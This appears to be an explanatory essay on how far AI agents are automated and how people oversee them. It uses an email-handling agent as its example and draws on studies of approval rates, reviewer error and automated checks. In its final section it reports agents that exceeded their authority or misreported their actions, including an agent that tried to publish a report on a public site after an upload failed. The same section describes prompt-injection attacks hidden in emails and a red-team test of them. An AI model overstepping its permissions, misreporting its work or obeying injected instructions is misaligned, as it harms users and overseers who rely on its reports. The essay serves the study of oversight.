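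| Sends replies itself | (2, 2, 2, 2) | A log of sent messages | Future replies, but none already sent |

Each profile matches or exceeds the one above it at every stage, so the degree of automation (DOA) rises down the table. Some of the numbers are debatable. For example, the ranking agent could also get a 1 for analysis, since it has to understand a message to judge its urgency, but this would not change the order.

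Ranking leaves every message in the inbox, but if the operator has time for only 50 of 200 messages, she never reads the other 150. A summary can also omit important details from a message she does see. If a customer threatens to cancel unless refunded by Friday, and the summary includes only the refund request, the operator may not answer until the following week. She controls every reply in both cases, but she can still leave one out or send it too late.

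When the agent proposes replies, the operator no longer has to work out an answer, and the generation effect suggests that she will remember less about each case. When the agent sends them, she can switch it off after a bad reply but cannot take the reply back. Anthropic's study of how people use its AI agents, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

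### What repetition changes

An agent may go through the four stages dozens of times before it proposes anything, and each action affects what it reads next. Suppose a customer writes that the company promised her a 20 per cent discount. The agent searches for her invoice number, opens three of the eleven results and finds the standard price. It then checks the price list, which shows the same price, and drafts a refusal. The promise was in a sales manager's email that mentioned the customer's name but not the invoice number, so the search didn't find it.

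The operator sees a draft that agrees with the invoice and the price list. She can approve or reject it, but nothing on the screen shows that the agent missed the email. Approving each step separately would help only a little, because a search for an invoice number looks sensible. She has control over the reply, but not over which information the agent selected to write it.

To control the selection, she would have to influence the search itself, for instance by requiring the agent to read all of a customer's correspondence from the past year. An suggests a similar range of levels for agents that look up health information. At the low end, the agent searches sources the user has chosen, while at the high end it chooses the sources itself, based on the user's past searches.

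*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives an example of an agent whose user mainly approves things. The user asks for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. The agent finds its own sources, skips articles that need a password unless the user supplies one, and decides which datasets to analyse. It consults the user about passwords, access to an analysis tool and the format of the report. The user therefore decides matters of format, such as whether to use bullet points, but has hardly any say in what evidence the report uses.

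If the agent sends replies itself, its mistakes also affect what other people write. The customer may answer the refusal with an angry complaint, which the agent reads as a new message from a difficult customer. By the time the operator looks at the log, the original question about the discount may be several messages back.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, that a log is not always enough to judge whether an agent has done its job. If two situations leave exactly the same record of inputs, outputs and actions, but the agent has done its job in only one of them, anyone who judges by the record alone must give the same verdict in both and will be wrong in one. For example, a reader cannot tell from a paper's bibliography whether a cited work exists.

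The discount is a similar case. If the agent never finds the sales manager's email, its log is the same whether or not that email exists, so neither a person nor a second AI system can tell from the log that the agent missed something. Somebody has to bring in information from outside, perhaps by asking the sales manager. Li and colleagues use the term "anchor" for the point where such information or human judgement enters a system.

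### Where people check the work

Li and colleagues use the four stages to decide where to keep human judgement. Designers first assess the task, including how easily someone can verify the output and whether mistakes are reversible. They then decide which stages will rely on human or institutional judgement, and make sure the people responsible have the evidence, time and power to act. For work that sets goals, such as policy, the AI can do the analysis while an authorised person or institution makes the decision.

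In the email example, the agent could summarise complaints about the refund policy and a manager could decide whether to change it. This division is sensible, but it doesn't remove the selection problem. If the agent overlooks complaints that never use the word "refund", the manager decides based on incomplete evidence. The analysis may need an outside check too, by the paper's argument about records.

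Li and colleagues also calculate how much work an agent can do between checks. They assume that each unit of work is correct with probability *p*, or better, if everything before it was correct. If the whole stretch should be correct with a probability of at least *τ*, the longest allowable stretch is:

L = ln *τ* / ln *p*, rounded down

With *p* at 0.95 and *τ* at 0.5, the maximum is 13 units. Most companies would want better than even odds, so a *τ* of 0.9 is more realistic, but it allows only two units. Raising *p* to 0.99 while keeping *τ* at 0.9 would allow ten.

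Even then, the benefit of the checks depends on how reliably they correct errors. In an example with 100 units and a check after every 13, Li and colleagues assume that each check corrects an existing error 99 per cent of the time. The risk that at least one check leaves an error in place is then at most 3.8 per cent.

A person can check an agent by approving its actions in advance, monitoring it while it works or reviewing a batch of actions afterwards. A company might require approval for refunds above a certain amount, because refunded money is hard to recover. Monitoring suits slower work, where the person has time to notice a problem and interrupt.

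Reviewing replies in batches after they are sent can reveal a pattern of errors, though it cannot stop a bad email. If 2 per cent of replies are wrong, a random sample of 50 replies has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one wrong reply. The sample should also include messages the agent left unanswered, because a review of sent replies alone would miss any customer the agent ignored.

A company could relax these checks as the agent proves reliable. That saves effort, but a good record with routine messages is weak evidence of how the agent will handle rare ones. By then, the operator may also have had little recent practice handling difficult cases herself.

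### Other ways of classifying agents

Feng and colleagues classify agents by the user's role. An operator directs everything, and the agent helps on request. This use of "operator" is narrower than the one in human factors. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads, and an approver only removes obstacles and signs off on important actions. At the highest level of autonomy, the user is an observer who can read the logs and use an emergency off switch.

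On this scale, the ranking and summarising agents would probably share the lowest level, because the operator runs the work in both cases. The stage profile distinguishes them, which matters because a summary can hide information that a ranked list still shows. The user roles can distinguish agents that have the same stage profile. Of two agents with the profile (2, 2, 2, 1), one might keep the operator more involved in the decision by asking what she wants to offer the customer before it drafts a reply, while the other only presents a finished draft.

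Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so a highly capable agent can still ask for approval before every action. They also point out that a level 4 agent needing only a simple approval may be about as risky as a level 5 agent needing none. This fits the human factors evidence, since an approval protects people only if the person giving it is likely to notice a mistake.

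*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the scale of five user roles to help companies assess the risks of agents they build. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels for software work and relates each to a range on the older ten-level scale.

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) inspected the code that connects a language model to its tools. They scored two aspects of impact: what actions the code allows and how far it isolates the agent from other systems. They also scored three aspects of oversight, including whether the agent has to consult a person and whether people can see what it does. The method is cheap and avoids harm during testing because nobody has to run the agent.

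Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, a toolkit for making agents, for autonomy. Eight applications could run arbitrary code, and seven had agents that never consulted a user. Overall agreement between the scorers was fairly good (a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance), but it fell to 0.30 for the actions an agent could take. Such low agreement is worrying for a measure of autonomy, though developers can add their own tools, which makes the code harder to judge.

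Code can also make oversight look stronger than it is. AutoGen can be set to ask for human input after every step, but developers can add an automatic reply that lets the agent continue if nobody answers in time. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They suggest that the answer depends on what kind of action needs approval. A stage profile partly answers the question by recording separately who selects the information and who approves the action.

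*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats autonomy as one of five dimensions that make a system an agent, along with interaction with an environment, learning, pursuit of goals, and consistency over time. The compendium collects tests for each dimension, partly because researchers use the word "agent" for very different systems.

The agent in the email example could also learn from the operator's habits. If she ignores a supplier's messages for a month, it may start ranking them last. Its stage profile stays (1, 0, 0, 0), but she now sees different information. A company could use the compendium to test how well an agent learns, and the profile to work out what the operator might miss as a result.

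### How often people approve and interrupt

The best figures on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of its coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Anthropic concluded that experienced users stop approving each action and start monitoring the work.

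This is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect sign of monitoring. Only 32 per cent of them were to supply missing technical information or corrections, while 17 per cent were because the agent was slow or did too much. Anthropic acknowledged that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. Above all, the figures cannot be used to measure complacency, because they don't show how many mistakes users failed to interrupt.

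Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. Few people will watch a screen for that long, so monitoring probably works worst on the longest tasks.

The agent also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent). Such questions let the operator take part in the decision, but only when the agent is uncertain. In the discount example, the agent had no reason to ask, because everything it had read was consistent.

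Anthropic also examined about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions in the simplest tasks and 67 per cent in complex ones. Only 0.8 per cent of all actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic's model Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true involvement was probably lower.

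The same data show that an agent can have high autonomy but low DOA. Claude rated each action's autonomy from 1 to 10, and agents that monitored email and alerted people to urgent business messages averaged 7.5. They worked with little human direction, but people still decided how to respond, so their DOA was low.

Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Emails can't be tested this way, so an operator who supervised an email agent the same way might find fewer of its mistakes.

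In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace manual approval by default on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests to carry out an action, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with these requests switched off.

People who approve 97 per cent of requests may still be reviewing them carefully, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent if one request in a thousand were dangerous. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presented for approval, which is more informative. They may have disliked many of those plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently did more than click "yes". A plan might also state which correspondence the agent will search, giving an email operator some control over the selection in advance.

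### Experiments on reviewing an agent's work

Researchers have to know where the mistakes are to find out what people miss. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked with the coding agent in a test environment. At one point, the text of a normal request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it.

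Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Wickens's model of attention would predict this drop, because people stop expecting a request to contain anything important. However, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest workers, in which case part of the drop would come from differences between testers.

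The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those, so a person and the check together would have stopped 943, hardly more than the check alone. People might do better if they saw only the few requests that the check flagged as doubtful, but the study did not test this.

An independent replication would be useful, because the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects and Anthropic published the result in support of a product change. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that constant requests for confirmation do not keep people safe, but pointed out that the automated check still missed 11 per cent of the commands.

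The result also shows how much the calculation by Li and colleagues depends on how often checks correct errors. If each check corrected an error 13.6 per cent of the time instead of 99 per cent, the upper limit on the risk over 100 units would rise from 3.8 to nearly 99 per cent. This is only an illustration, because refusing a dangerous command isn't the same as correcting a mistake, but frequent checks guarantee little if reviewers approve nearly everything.

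In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) compared an AI agent's easy-to-see mistakes with its hard-to-see ones. The 36 participants completed programming tasks with the agent, whose code was sometimes faulty. Some faults made the code visibly fail its checks, while others passed. The researchers recorded where participants looked and what they did, and asked them about the task.

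Participants noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent faults, even when they were very confident. Some made only general checks or never ran a test that could reveal the fault. Others had the evidence in front of them but misread it, like the students in the life-support simulation who opened the right readings without taking them in. An email agent's mistakes are mostly silent, because it can send a customer a wrong answer without any visible failure.

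Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said that even a long exchange with an agent could be mindless if the user only answered "yes", "no" or "fix this". Another felt that her coding skills were getting rusty. A third became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. The interviewees were sometimes less careful on purpose because a task mattered little, which is often reasonable. At other times they realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking.

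Noticing a bad result is also not enough to correct it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) treats reviewing agents that operate computers as locating and defining errors. If the email operator suspects that the refusal is wrong but doesn't know why, she may reject the draft and get a more polite refusal. To correct the mistake, she has to trace it to the first search.

Adding a person to an AI system does not always improve the result. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Reviewers can miss an error or change a correct answer into a wrong one.

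### What the agent was not asked to do

A stage profile records what people delegated to an agent, not everything the agent can do. An agent asked to summarise email has the profile (2, 2, 0, 0), but it could also send a message if its account allows that. Feng and colleagues make a related distinction between autonomy, which is how far an agent works without its user, and agency, which depends partly on its tools.

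*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) analysed users' accounts of delegation that went wrong. Some agents exceeded their authority, and others misreported what they had done. When an agent misreports its actions, the user has to either rely on a report that may be false or examine the detailed record of what the agent did.

An agent can go beyond its assigned task while trying to complete it. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt. Nobody had given the agent the choice of using a public site, so no profile of its autonomy written beforehand would have included that choice.

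Outsiders can also try to change what an email agent does by hiding instructions in the messages they send it, a technique called prompt injection. Anthropic paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 such attacks ten times each on three of Anthropic's models with the automated check switched on, and none succeeded. If the ten attempts at each attack are treated as one trial, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent. The attacks were also designed in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep trying new ones.

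Willison wanted more independent confirmation and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. A company that wants only email summaries can give the agent an account with permission to read messages but not send them. A hidden instruction could still distort a summary, but the agent could not use that account to email customers.
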